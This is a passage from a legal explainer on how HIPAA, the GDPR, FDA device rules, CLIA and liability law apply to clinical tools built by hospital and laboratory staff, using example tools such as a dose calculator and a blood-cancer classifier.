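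Builders often hope to avoid all of this by removing patients' names, but HIPAA's standard for de-identified data is much stricter. The simpler of its two methods requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers and almost all dates more precise than a year. The Loma Linda file would have failed this test because it included record numbers and dates of birth, even if it contained no names. The other method requires an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

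If PHI gets out, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. If the hospital logged every request to the database, it might be able to prove that only the security team opened it. Without those logs, it may have to notify every patient in the database within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also tell the federal government within the same period.

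### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR divides responsibility in a similar way. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which for a ward tool is normally the hospital. A company that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a processor and needs a written contract. The builder can also become a controller, for instance by copying patient data to develop a commercial product, and would then be personally responsible for complying with the law.

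Health data gets extra protection, and a controller such as a hospital needs a specific legal ground to use it. Providing care is one such ground, so the hospital does not always need patients' consent. It must still tell patients which companies or kinds of company receive their data, and a practice that sends recordings to two AI services would have to disclose this. If a company is outside the European Economic Area, as many AI companies are, the hospital also needs a lawful basis for the transfer.

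The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This is a written account of what the tool does with the data, what could go wrong and how the controller will prevent it. Large-scale use of health data requires an assessment, so a hospital-wide version of Tool B would probably need one. A doctor practising alone may not reach that scale, so the smallest practices can sometimes lawfully skip the assessment, though they still have to keep the data secure and are the least likely to have a security team.

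The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach is far shorter than HIPAA's. The controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must inform patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The UK's version of the law has the same deadline. The Ontario hospital, which is not subject to HIPAA or the GDPR, notified its regulator and the patients 85 days after the note-taker's email went out. If the deadlines had run from that email, the hospital would have missed both, even though it knew which meeting, patients and recipients were involved.

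## When does US law treat a clinician's tool as a medical device?

Device law applies to a tool because of what it is for, whereas HIPAA applies because of the data it handles, so even a calculator that stores nothing can be a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as any instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition makes no exception for code that an AI wrote. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, looks at what software does, regardless of whether it runs on a phone, a ward computer or a website, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022).

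A product's intended use is the purpose that the people responsible for it have in mind, judged from outward evidence. FDA can infer it from labels, advertising, spoken or written statements and how the product reaches its users. FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a small light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but it is one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

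A staff-built tool rarely has a label or an advertisement, so the evidence of its intended use would be the heading on the screen, the instructions to the coding agent, or an email offering it to colleagues. If the nurse's email offering Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, recommended it for dosing, a line on the screen reading "for education only" would not help much.

Many staff-built tools do not meet the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's list of software that is not a device includes programs that manage doctors' shifts, schedule beds, find billing codes, or record a consultation and send the recording to the patient. FDA assesses each function separately, so one app can be partly a device. If Nedoszytko offered postvisit.ai in the United States, the recording function would probably not be a device, but the function that answers patients' questions about side effects might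 well be.

Other tools meet the definition, but FDA chooses not to apply the rules to them because the risk is low, a policy called enforcement discretion. The policy covers simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians use routinely, such as body mass index, the Glasgow Coma Scale and a baby's due date. The eye-clinic calculator that counts weeks since the last injection is at least as simple as a due-date estimator, so FDA probably wouldn't apply the rules to it either.

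### The four criteria for decision support

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the device definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Act. A software function must meet all four of the section's criteria to be excluded. The examples below come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, and from a public briefing on it.

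| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor | Suggests follow-up from a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Measures a suspected nodule on the scan itself |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Adds a diagnosis to a radiology summary using information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources |
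| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Gives a doctor a ranked list of glaucoma treatments | Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a diabetic patient to use |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure with the guideline, the patient's matching data and a note of anything missing | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies or showing which ones best match the patient |

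The first two criteria depend on the kind of data the software takes in. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples show that the line is hard to draw. Software that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements from the patient record remains a device, even though each measurement is just a number in the record. So does software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a standard set of blood tests, and suggests several possible intravenous fluids meets the first three criteria.

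Anyone building with a coding agent can change a tool's input with a one-sentence request. A nurse who asks the agent to use the last ten readings instead of the latest one, for example, could turn an unregulated tool into a medical device without noticing.

The third criterion requires the user to be a health care professional, which FDA takes to mean anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses and pharmacists. The tool must also make recommendations, not give orders. In FDA's view, a list of options meets this criterion, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not, because it directs the clinician's judgement instead of informing it.

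### What changed in January 2026

FDA published an earlier interpretation of the criteria in 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). A second version followed on January 29 and removed some leftover wording about time-critical decisions. FDA lists the January 2026 guidance as final, but it is not legally binding, and the statutory criteria have not changed.

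The most important change concerns software that gives only one answer. FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that refers a patient with chronic back pain either to a surgeon or to nonsurgical treatment. FDA staff confirmed at the briefing in March that a single risk score can qualify too (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

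The guidance does not explain how FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate, as the National Law Review notes. The antibiotic example makes this harder to understand, since doctors can often choose among several reasonable drugs for the same infection. Perhaps FDA means that the output should be acceptable to a competent clinician, but a lawyer could fairly read the words more strictly.

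Enforcement discretion is also weaker protection than exclusion from the definition. Under the Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded software back under FDA's authority, but only by giving notice, taking comments and issuing a final order with a finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA can withdraw its discretion just by revising a guidance document, and it revised this one twice in January 2026.

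The revision also moved time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. FDA reasons that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider anything else. The trial in Pakistan, in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores, suggests that physicians can be misled even without an emergency. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

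There is no fixed time limit, however. The clinician must have enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. At the briefing, FDA staff said that warning about harm within 24 hours does not always make software a device, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make it one.

### Showing the basis for a recommendation

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its documentation provide:

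- the intended use, the intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of how it works, what data it relies on and how well it did in testing;
- the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

A builder may use another approach if it allows a real review. FDA also warns against giving the clinician too much detail and wants the most useful information first.

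One of FDA's failing examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it still fails because the clinician cannot see which parts of the record it uses, whether the training and test cases were independent, or which factors led to the recommendation.

Vibe coding makes the plain-language account difficult. A nurse who has never read Tool B's code can copy the agent's description of it, but cannot know whether the description is right. If the tool silently fills in the invented default weight of 70 kg, it hides the most important fact, that the patient's weight is missing. A version that shows "weight missing, no dose calculated" gives the clinician what FDA asks for. Both versions use the same formula, but only the one that reports the missing weight has a good claim to meet the fourth criterion.

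FDA staff said in March that software containing a language model can meet it too, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for the model's recommendation. The model's own explanation may not be enough, since it can be fluent but wrong, just as the recommendation can. Links to supporting passages in the patient's notes would be more convincing.

On January 7, 2026, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider shift in how FDA regulates digital health. The withdrawal does not change which tools are devices, but builders have lost an official outline of the evidence they should collect. However, the CDS guidance that FDA reissued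 three weeks later still lists the document among its existing policies and links to the copy kept by the international group of regulators that wrote it.

### Clinicians who build for their own patients

A company that makes a device normally has to register with FDA, list the device, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries. Many devices also need FDA clearance or approval before they can be sold. But licensed practitioners do not have to register if they make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice" (21 CFR 807.65(d), in eCFR, *Exemptions for device establishments*, 2026).

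FDA's 2022 software policy applies the exemption to apps. In its example, Dr. XYZ builds an app that records a patient's heart rhythm through an electrode attached to a smartphone, and gives it to patients to use for 24 hours. FDA does not consider Dr. XYZ a manufacturer, so the doctor need not register, list the app or submit it for review, even if other physicians in the same group practice give it to their patients. The exemption is generous, since a heart monitor is plainly a device, but it ends when Dr. XYZ labels or promotes the app for general use by other physicians.

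It is less clear who else can rely on it. The regulation names physicians, dentists and optometrists as examples. The underlying statute refers to practitioners licensed to "prescribe or administer drugs or devices", which could include nurses, since they administer drugs. A medical physicist or a laboratory scientist would find it harder to argue that they qualify.

Lawyers could also disagree about whether a hospital counts as a practice. Dr. XYZ's group practice is a collection of physicians, and FDA does not mention a hospital with thousands of employees. The same regulation exempts hospital staff who provide a service using a "previously manufactured device", but that describes someone using a device rather than building one. *Exemption from premarket notification* (eCFR, 2026) also exempts certain custom devices, including some made for one physician's own use, but this exemption would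 be a poor fit for a calculator that the whole ward uses.

Section 1006 of the Act protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a "legally marketed device" for any condition, which is why doctors may use an approved device for purposes FDA never reviewed. This limit on FDA is narrower than builders sometimes assume. It does not prevent FDA from regulating everything a doctor does for a patient, and a home-made device that needed clearance and never got it is not obviously "legally marketed."

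In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), a case about a drug, doctors in Colorado argued that they were practising medicine when they took stem cells from patients, grew them in a laboratory and injected them back. A federal appeals court rejected this broad version of the argument and held that FDA could regulate the cell mixture. Although software raises different issues and the exemption for Dr. XYZ did not apply, the case shows that treating only one's own patients is not a complete defence.

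Neither protection extends far beyond the builder's own practice. Selling the tool to another hospital would make the builder a manufacturer if the tool is a device. Giving it away and recommending that others use it could do the same, because FDA's test depends on promotion and general availability, not price. A public web page is harder to judge. Jun and colleagues put their laser surgery calculator online while advising other centres to build their own. A US surgeon who did this could argue that the advice showed no intention to supply others, but FDA could reply that anyone can use the page.

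Calling a tool research does not exempt it from regulation. People who make devices solely for research do not have to register with FDA, but a study on patients may fall under FDA's rules for investigational devices and need approval from an ethics board.

FDA's two guidance documents and the March briefing mention no enforcement action against a clinician who built software for their own patients. That is weak evidence of how FDA behaves, because guidance rarely covers individual cases. FDA also cannot easily act against a tool it does not know about, and under the exemption, builders do not have to notify the agency.

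### Classifying Tool A

Tool A, the discharge letter drafter, is meant to save typing. A program that only rearranges what is in the notes is arguably not for diagnosis or treatment. If so, it is not a device, and there is no need to apply the four criteria.

Even if FDA disagreed because the next doctor will rely on the letter to treat the patient, Tool A would still have a good case under the criteria. It reads written notes and test results, not images or signals, and its user is a doctor. FDA's examples of software that meets the first three criteria include a program that gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers. The junior doctor can also check the draft against the notes, and usually has time to do so.

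The model may add content that is not in the notes. If a draft suggests stopping a drug or names a diagnosis that nobody made, Tool A has given a clinical recommendation, possibly based only on the model's training. The builder can limit this with the instructions in the script. An instruction to report only what the notes contain would be written evidence of a narrow intended use, though not conclusive evidence if the junior doctor knew that the model regularly failed to follow it. An instruction to "suggest any changes to treatment" would be evidence of a wider intended use.

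FDA's guidance contains no example of a language model that writes letters, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. Tool A is probably not a device as long as it summarises and a doctor actually checks each letter.

### Classifying Tool B

Tool B is simpler software but a harder legal question, because its purpose is to choose a dose.

1. **Is it for treatment?** Yes. The nurse built it to decide how much of a drug a patient gets, so it meets the basic definition of a device unless an exclusion applies.
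2. **Is it a simple calculator?** Half of it probably is. The Cockcroft-Gault formula is not on FDA's list of examples, but medical schools teach it and clinicians use it all the time. Looking up a dose is an extra step that none of the calculators on the list performs.
3. **What data does it use?** Age, sex, weight and one creatinine result are medical information, so the first two criteria are no obstacle. If the nurse had the agent add a warning based on creatinine results over several days, lawyers could argue over whether this was more like the daily metabolic panel or the repeated troponin tests.
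4. **Does it recommend or direct?** It shows one dose, which on FDA's reading normally fails the third criterion. There are two replies. If the drug's label gives exactly one dose for that level of kidney function, only one option may be clinically appropriate, and FDA would exercise discretion. Alternatively, FDA accepts software that gives recommendations on a drug consistent with its current approved label, and Tool B might fit that description if its table came from the label and not from local custom.
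5. **Can the nurse check the answer?** Only if the screen shows the formula, the values entered, the row of the dosing table and the table's date, and refuses to guess a missing weight. The nurse also needs time, so a version for emergency drugs would be much more likely to fail.

An opponent could cite FDA's 2022 policy, which lists software that uses patient-specific data to "calculate dosage or create a dosage plan for radiation therapy" among the devices it actively regulates. This doesn't cover Tool B if "for radiation therapy" applies to both halves of the phrase, but it could cover any dose calculator if those words apply only to the second half. The sentence allows both readings, though the first seems better because the examples beside it also concern radiation or high-risk monitoring.

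A careful version of Tool B is therefore probably either not a device or within FDA's enforcement discretion. The version with the silent default probably is a device. If so, the nurse would have to rely on the practitioner exemption, which may not cover nurses or hospitals. Tool C, the blood-cancer classifier, raises further questions because it is part of a laboratory's testing.

The nurse can email informal questions to FDA. For a fee, FDA will also give a written view on how it classifies a product, generally within 60 days. Few people would wait that long over a tool that took an afternoon to build, but a hospital planning to use it on every ward might.

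### Who answers for harm

A patient who gets twice the right dose can sue for malpractice whether or not the calculator was a device. Malpractice is mostly a matter of state law. The patient generally has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard expected of a reasonable clinician, and thereby injured them. FDA's decision not to enforce its rules is no defence, although evidence that the tool was lawful and well tested would help the clinician.

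Suppose Tool B fills in 70 kg for the 45 kg woman, a nurse passes on the dose and a doctor prescribes it. The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor should have noticed that the dose was too high for a frail woman of 80, and that the nurse should have entered her weight. The lawyer could also argue that the nurse who built the tool was careless to give it to colleagues without testing what it did when the weight was left blank. A clinician who only uses a bad tool can say that it looked trustworthy, but the builder was responsible for testing it.

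Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the nurse built the calculator for the ward, used it on shift and shared it with other staff, it seems a weak defense for the hospital to say that nobody employed the nurse to write software. Hospitals have more limited responsibility for the many US doctors who are not their employees.

Many states also hold a hospital responsible for its own failures, such as poor policies or supervision. The hospital's ignorance of Tool B may then be part of the complaint instead of a defence. Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI recommends overseeing internally developed AI tools, and a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does. The hospital could answer that Tool B contains no AI.

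Product liability, under which a patient can sometimes recover without proving carelessness, is less likely to apply to a tool that hospital staff built. It mainly covers companies that sell products, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A hospital that buys a calculator can negotiate a contract that makes the vendor share the cost of a claim, but it has no vendor to share that cost when its own staff made the tool. The hospital also doesn't get the protection that the Supreme Court recognised in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where FDA's approval of a high-risk device blocked many claims under state law.

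Insurance may not cover someone who builds a tool for others to use. Malpractice policies generally cover professional services, which clearly include giving a drug to a patient. They may not cover writing a program that other people use on their own patients, depending on the policy's wording. A hospital's insurance normally covers employees for work within their jobs, so coverage may depend on whether building the tool was part of the job. It is sensible for a builder to ask the insurer before sharing the tool and to get the answer in writing.

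### The anti-discrimination rule

One federal rule applies to many staff-built tools whether or not they are devices. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including almost every US hospital. One of its implementing regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties took effect in May 2025.

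Tool B uses two of them, since the Cockcroft-Gault formula includes the patient's age and sex. This does not make the formula unlawful. Age and sex affect how much creatinine the body produces, so leaving them out could make the doses less accurate. But the hospital should know that the tool uses them and be able to explain why. Race has a much worse history in kidney function equations. Widely used ones included an adjustment for Black patients that could make their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delay their treatment. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended dropping it.

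The silent default could also harm some groups more than others. Filling in 70 kg overestimates kidney function in lighter patients, who are more often women and very old people. Whether an accidental error like this would count as unlawful discrimination is debatable, but checking subgroups separately would reveal the error.

The rule still applies after an October 2025 decision by a federal court in Mississippi, which struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2 notice from HHS in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions. Section 92.210 is not among them, and HHS states that the other provisions remain in force.

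The rule's definition of a decision support tool includes non-automated tools, so it can apply to a paper dosing chart as well as a program. The hospital's duty to look for such tools therefore covers Tool B, even though the calculator contains no AI.

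## What rules apply when a laboratory builds AI into its own tests?

Tool C, the classifier that flags possible blood cancer, runs in a medical laboratory, and US law treats laboratories differently from wards. A laboratory that wants to offer a new test can buy an FDA-cleared kit or develop its own test. A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Modifying a cleared kit, for instance to use it on a different type of sample, generally also creates an LDT.

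Laboratories develop tests mainly because nobody sells what they need. The disease may be too rare to interest a manufacturer, or research may have moved ahead of the available kits. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, gives the example of tests for BRCA1 and BRCA2, inherited mutations that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. These tests became standard care, and some laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) have later been incorporated into FDA-cleared kits. In 2024 FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 LDTs, an average of about 67 each, and that laboratories would add about 10,000 a year.

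### FDA's 2024 rule

Two federal laws could apply to an LDT. FDA regulates devices under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which set quality standards for laboratories.

Congress gave FDA most of its device powers in 1976, but for decades FDA chose not to use them on most LDTs. In the early years, hospital laboratories typically made these tests in small numbers, and their specialists performed them by hand. FDA suggested in 1992 that it had authority over LDTs, then assured laboratories that objected that it did not intend to use that authority routinely. In 2014 it proposed phasing in regulation over nine years, but dropped the plan after a congressional committee told it to seek legislation instead. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

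By 2024 some laboratories were selling complex genetic tests nationwide, and FDA argued that these differed little from a manufacturer's products. Its rule of May 6, 2024 added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the regulatory definition of in vitro diagnostic products, which are used to test samples taken from the body. FDA planned to enforce device law in stages over four years, beginning with duties such as reporting harm and ending with review before a test is offered. It intended not to enforce some requirements for certain tests, including existing ones and those that New York State had approved. FDA estimated the total cost over 20 years at $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion.

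### The Texas decision

Two laboratory associations and several others sued. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule, which cancelled it nationwide.

Jordan held that an LDT is a professional service, not a device. Every item in the statutory definition of a device, from "instrument" to "in vitro reagent", is a physical object. Laboratory staff use such objects, but that does not make their work a device, just as using an X-ray machine does not make a radiologist's work a device. Jordan also reasoned that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988 if FDA already had power over the same tests. On FDA's theory, laboratories would have been breaking the law for almost fifty years, protected only by the agency's choice not to enforce it.

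FDA had argued that the reagents, instruments and other parts of a test work together to produce a result, and that they form an "apparatus" or "contrivance" whoever assembles them. FDA also saw no conflict between CLIA and device law, because CLIA governs how well a laboratory performs a test and device law governs whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. Clinical validity is a test's ability to identify or predict the condition it is meant for. Skilled staff could measure a substance perfectly and still tell the patient nothing useful if the substance has no real connection with the disease.

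The decision settled which agency has authority, and the government chose not to appeal (Levenson, 2025). On September 19, 2025, FDA published a rule restoring the old definition. Gonzalez (2025), in *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*, notes that in the new rule's economic analysis, FDA acknowledged that the 2024 rule might have cost more than it was worth. FDA's point about clinical validity is still a good one, but Papagiannopoulos concludes that no federal rule now covers clinical validity for most LDTs.

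### What the ruling means for software

The dispute was mostly about reagents and instruments, so lawyers have to work out how the outcome applies to software. Software can probably still be a device, because Congress excluded certain software from the device definition in 2016, which would have been pointless if no software could be one. A broader reading would limit devices to tangible things and so exclude all software. Jordan did cite *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that the word "articles" in a trade law does not cover digital files.

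A narrower reading is that software escapes device law when it forms part of a laboratory's service. Papagiannopoulos thinks parties could use the court's reasoning in future disputes over decision support software. Other courts do not have to follow it, however. The answer may well depend on how a laboratory uses its software:

- **An algorithm inside one laboratory's own test.** Suppose Tool C runs only on samples that the laboratory itself tests, and a specialist there examines the flagged ones and signs the report. The laboratory has a strong argument that the tool is part of a professional service. The argument would be weaker if the flag went straight to the ward, because no professional would then be exercising judgement on each sample.
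- **The same algorithm in other laboratories.** Jordan contrasted a laboratory's service with a kit packaged for commercial distribution. Selling Tool C to other hospitals looks much more like distributing a kit, so FDA would have a good case for treating it as a device. Sharing it between two laboratories in one hospital group is harder to judge. The court described LDTs as tests from a "single clinical laboratory" but, as Papagiannopoulos points out, did not explain what happens when more than one organisation develops a test.
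- **A script that routes or comments on results.** A script that sends every high potassium result to the doctor on call only moves data. The 2016 law excludes software that transfers, stores or displays laboratory results, unless its purpose includes interpreting or analysing them. If someone then asks a coding agent to add the comment "suggests iron deficiency" to certain blood counts, the script interprets results and loses that exclusion. It would have to qualify as decision support instead.

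Tool C is therefore probably not a device while only the laboratory that built it uses it, but this is far from settled. FDA could argue that the laboratory's test is the blood count, which it runs on a cleared analyser, and that the classifier is a separate product. On that view, Tool C would meet the basic device definition because it helps to diagnose a disease. It would be hard to qualify it as decision support unless the specialist could see why it flagged a sample. The practitioner exemption may not cover a laboratory scientist either, so the Texas ruling is such a builder's best defence.

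### What CLIA still requires

The ruling did not change CLIA, which applies to any facility that examines material from the human body to help diagnose, prevent or treat disease. A test that FDA has not cleared or approved counts as high-complexity by default, and a laboratory that performs such tests needs a director who is a licensed physician or has a doctorate in a relevant science.

A laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test without changing it only has to verify the manufacturer's performance figures. For its own test, it has to establish those figures itself, as Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) explains. The regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, lists the characteristics to establish. It was written for chemical and biological measurements, so applying it to a classifier takes some interpretation:

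| Characteristic | Usual meaning | A possible equivalent for Tool C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results agree with the true value | Flags agree with diagnoses that specialists have confirmed |
| Precision | Repeated measurements agree | A sample that goes through the analyser twice gets the same answer twice |
| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount the test can detect | No clear equivalent |
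| Analytical specificity | Other substances do not distort the result | Clumped platelets or fatty blood do not trigger a flag |
| Reportable range | The range over which results are reliable | The lowest and highest blood counts on which the laboratory tested the classifier |
| Reference interval | Values to expect in healthy people | The usual scores of healthy people, perhaps with separate figures for children |

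Precision is worth testing even though the classifier always gives the same answer for the same numbers, because the analyser's numbers vary slightly from run to run. The classifier could flag a sample near the threshold on one run but not the next.

"Analytical sensitivity" is also easy to confuse with the share of cancers that Tool C catches, which measures clinical validity. The regulation does not list that share by name, but it includes "any other performance characteristic required for test performance", and a sensible director would use those words to require it.

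The director has to ensure that the laboratory's methods give results good enough for patient care. The director can delegate much of this work but remains responsible for the methods, including Tool C if a scientist starts using it without telling anyone.

CLIA also covers what happens after the measurement. Under 42 CFR 493.1291, the laboratory needs an adequate system for getting results accurately to their final destination, expressly including calculated results. This rule covers a script that estimates kidney function from creatinine, as well as the script that routes potassium results. The regulation does not prescribe a method, but the laboratory could use a list of test cases, like the pharmacist's for Tool B, and compare the right answers with what appears in the patient's record. The Sheffield laboratory's wrong Down's syndrome risks were also calculated results.

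A laboratory has good reason to validate Tool C, even if it doesn't consider the tool a test because it reports no result and only changes the order in which a specialist looks at samples. A cancer sample that the tool fails to flag may wait longer than before, and CLIA's quality requirements cover the whole testing process.

Who runs the tool could matter more, because moving the same code to a different department could change which regulator oversees it. Epstein Becker Green describes a general consensus, based on CMS guidance, that CLIA does not regulate facilities that only analyse data. If a hospital's data team ran Tool C from another building, CLIA might not apply to that team's work. The team would also have a much weaker claim to be performing a laboratory service, so FDA's device rules would be more likely to apply.

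### Accreditation and New York State

CMS lets approved private organisations inspect laboratories against their own standards. One of the largest is the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which publishes its requirements as checklists. The 2025 edition came out in December 2025.

The most useful checklist item for staff-built tools is GEN.20315, although its title does not mention AI. Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, describes it as a new requirement that laboratories identify, control and monitor risks in advance. Laboratories are meant to start doing this when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. Tool C is at least a new workflow, so before switching it on, the laboratory should consider what happens to cancer samples that it fails to flag.

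CAP also revised its section on digital pathology, in which specialists examine scanned images instead of glass slides. It did so partly to keep up with developments in algorithms and AI, a member of the checklist committee told Newitt (2026). Laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality management systems, with checks on items such as scanning failures and differences between glass and digital readings, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation* (2025). These checks would be of little use for Tool C, which reads blood counts and not images. The edition's "AI disclaimer" only bars laboratories from using AI to manipulate the text of the checklists, which CAP regards as valuable intellectual property.

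None of these accounts of the new edition describes a separate requirement for validating AI. In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a CAP concept paper, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) wrote that pathology laboratories had no formal guidelines for this and proposed some. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2025) argues that the existing requirements can serve as general guidelines for machine learning in genetic tests of tumours. This is a reasonable starting point, since a laboratory that already documents its methods and investigates errors has much of what it needs. But general guidelines leave each director to decide what evidence is adequate.

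New York State goes further than CLIA. A laboratory that tests samples from the state needs a state permit, even if it is elsewhere, and the state reviews many LDTs itself. A New Jersey hospital that receives samples from a Manhattan clinic might therefore need New York to review a test that nobody outside the hospital would otherwise examine.

New York still sees a possible role for FDA after the Texas decision. In its *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), revised in February, the New York State Department of Health advises that digital pathology using any algorithm to help a pathologist make a diagnosis "may require approval from the Food and Drug Administration". This cautious guidance concerns images and does not settle the legal question, but a New York laboratory would be unwise to ignore it.

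### What these rules would miss in Tool C

Suppose the laboratory follows the rules conscientiously. The scientist tells the director about Tool C, they write down its purpose and risks, and they test it on old samples with known diagnoses. The director signs the validation report. This would be much better than a classifier that nobody else knows about, but several of the failures described earlier could still go undetected.

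CLIA does not set a minimum number of samples for establishing a test's accuracy or require the mix of samples to match what the laboratory usually receives. A director could therefore accept the misleading test set described earlier, in which half the samples came from cancer patients.

Drift is harder to catch, although CLIA has some relevant checks. A laboratory must run control samples and, for tests outside the official proficiency programmes, verify accuracy at least twice a year. Control samples mainly check the analyser. A new analyser that measures red cells as slightly larger could pass its own verification, because the difference would not change how a doctor reads the blood count, but still push many samples across Tool C's threshold. Rerunning the classifier on saved blood counts would not reveal the problem either, because those counts came from the old analyser and the results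 would be the same as before.

A less familiar CLIA requirement, 42 CFR 493.1281, says laboratories must have a system for noticing results that do not fit the patient's age, sex or diagnosis, or the usual distribution of results. If the laboratory treats Tool C's flags as results, it has a legal reason to chart how many samples the tool flags each week.

The rules also don't require separate accuracy figures for subgroups. Tool C could work well on average but badly in children or in people with sickle cell disease, whose blood counts are already unusual. In a February position statement, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, a professional society, warned that limited or inconsistent data can make a model perform worse at other sites and in other patient groups (ADLM, 2026). A classifier that one scientist trained on a single hospital's old records relies on such limited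 data.

Changes to the model are mostly a problem when nobody notices them. If the scientist retrains Tool C on newer samples, the laboratory has changed its method and should establish its performance again. But a scientist who sees retraining as routine maintenance may not mention it. CLIA's rules also rest on the assumption that a laboratory knows its own method, so a laboratory that used an outside company's language model to write comments on results would need a contract guaranteeing notice of changes to the model.

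Inspections will not reliably find a hidden tool. Inspectors normally visit every two years and examine the laboratory's declared tests and its records. A script on a scientist's computer that changes the order of the work appears in neither unless somebody has written it down.

### Proposed changes in 2026

CLIA's technical standards have changed little since 1992, and the government is considering an update. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced a request for information, with comments due by September 14. They asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results, how they check its performance, and whether facilities that only analyse data should need a CLIA certificate. They also invited comments on establishing performance for tests that FDA has not cleared, and gave clinical validity as an example of what the rules might need to address. The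 request changes no rules, but Epstein Becker Green thinks formal proposals are possible, if not likely, within one to three years.

In its response, ADLM (2026) recommended holding AI tools to the same standards of expertise, validation and monitoring as traditional laboratory testing. This would prevent a laboratory from arguing that a classifier is "only software", but it would not by itself add the checks a classifier needs beyond those for a chemical test.

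On May 19, 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced a more detailed proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*. It would write the result of the Texas case into law by stating that LDTs are not devices. It would also settle much of the uncertainty about software. The bill's definition of a laboratory includes one that analyses "patient-specific digital laboratory data", with blood data as an example. A test could still be an LDT if its software runs outside the laboratory or if another company developed part of it, as long as the developing laboratory remains responsible.

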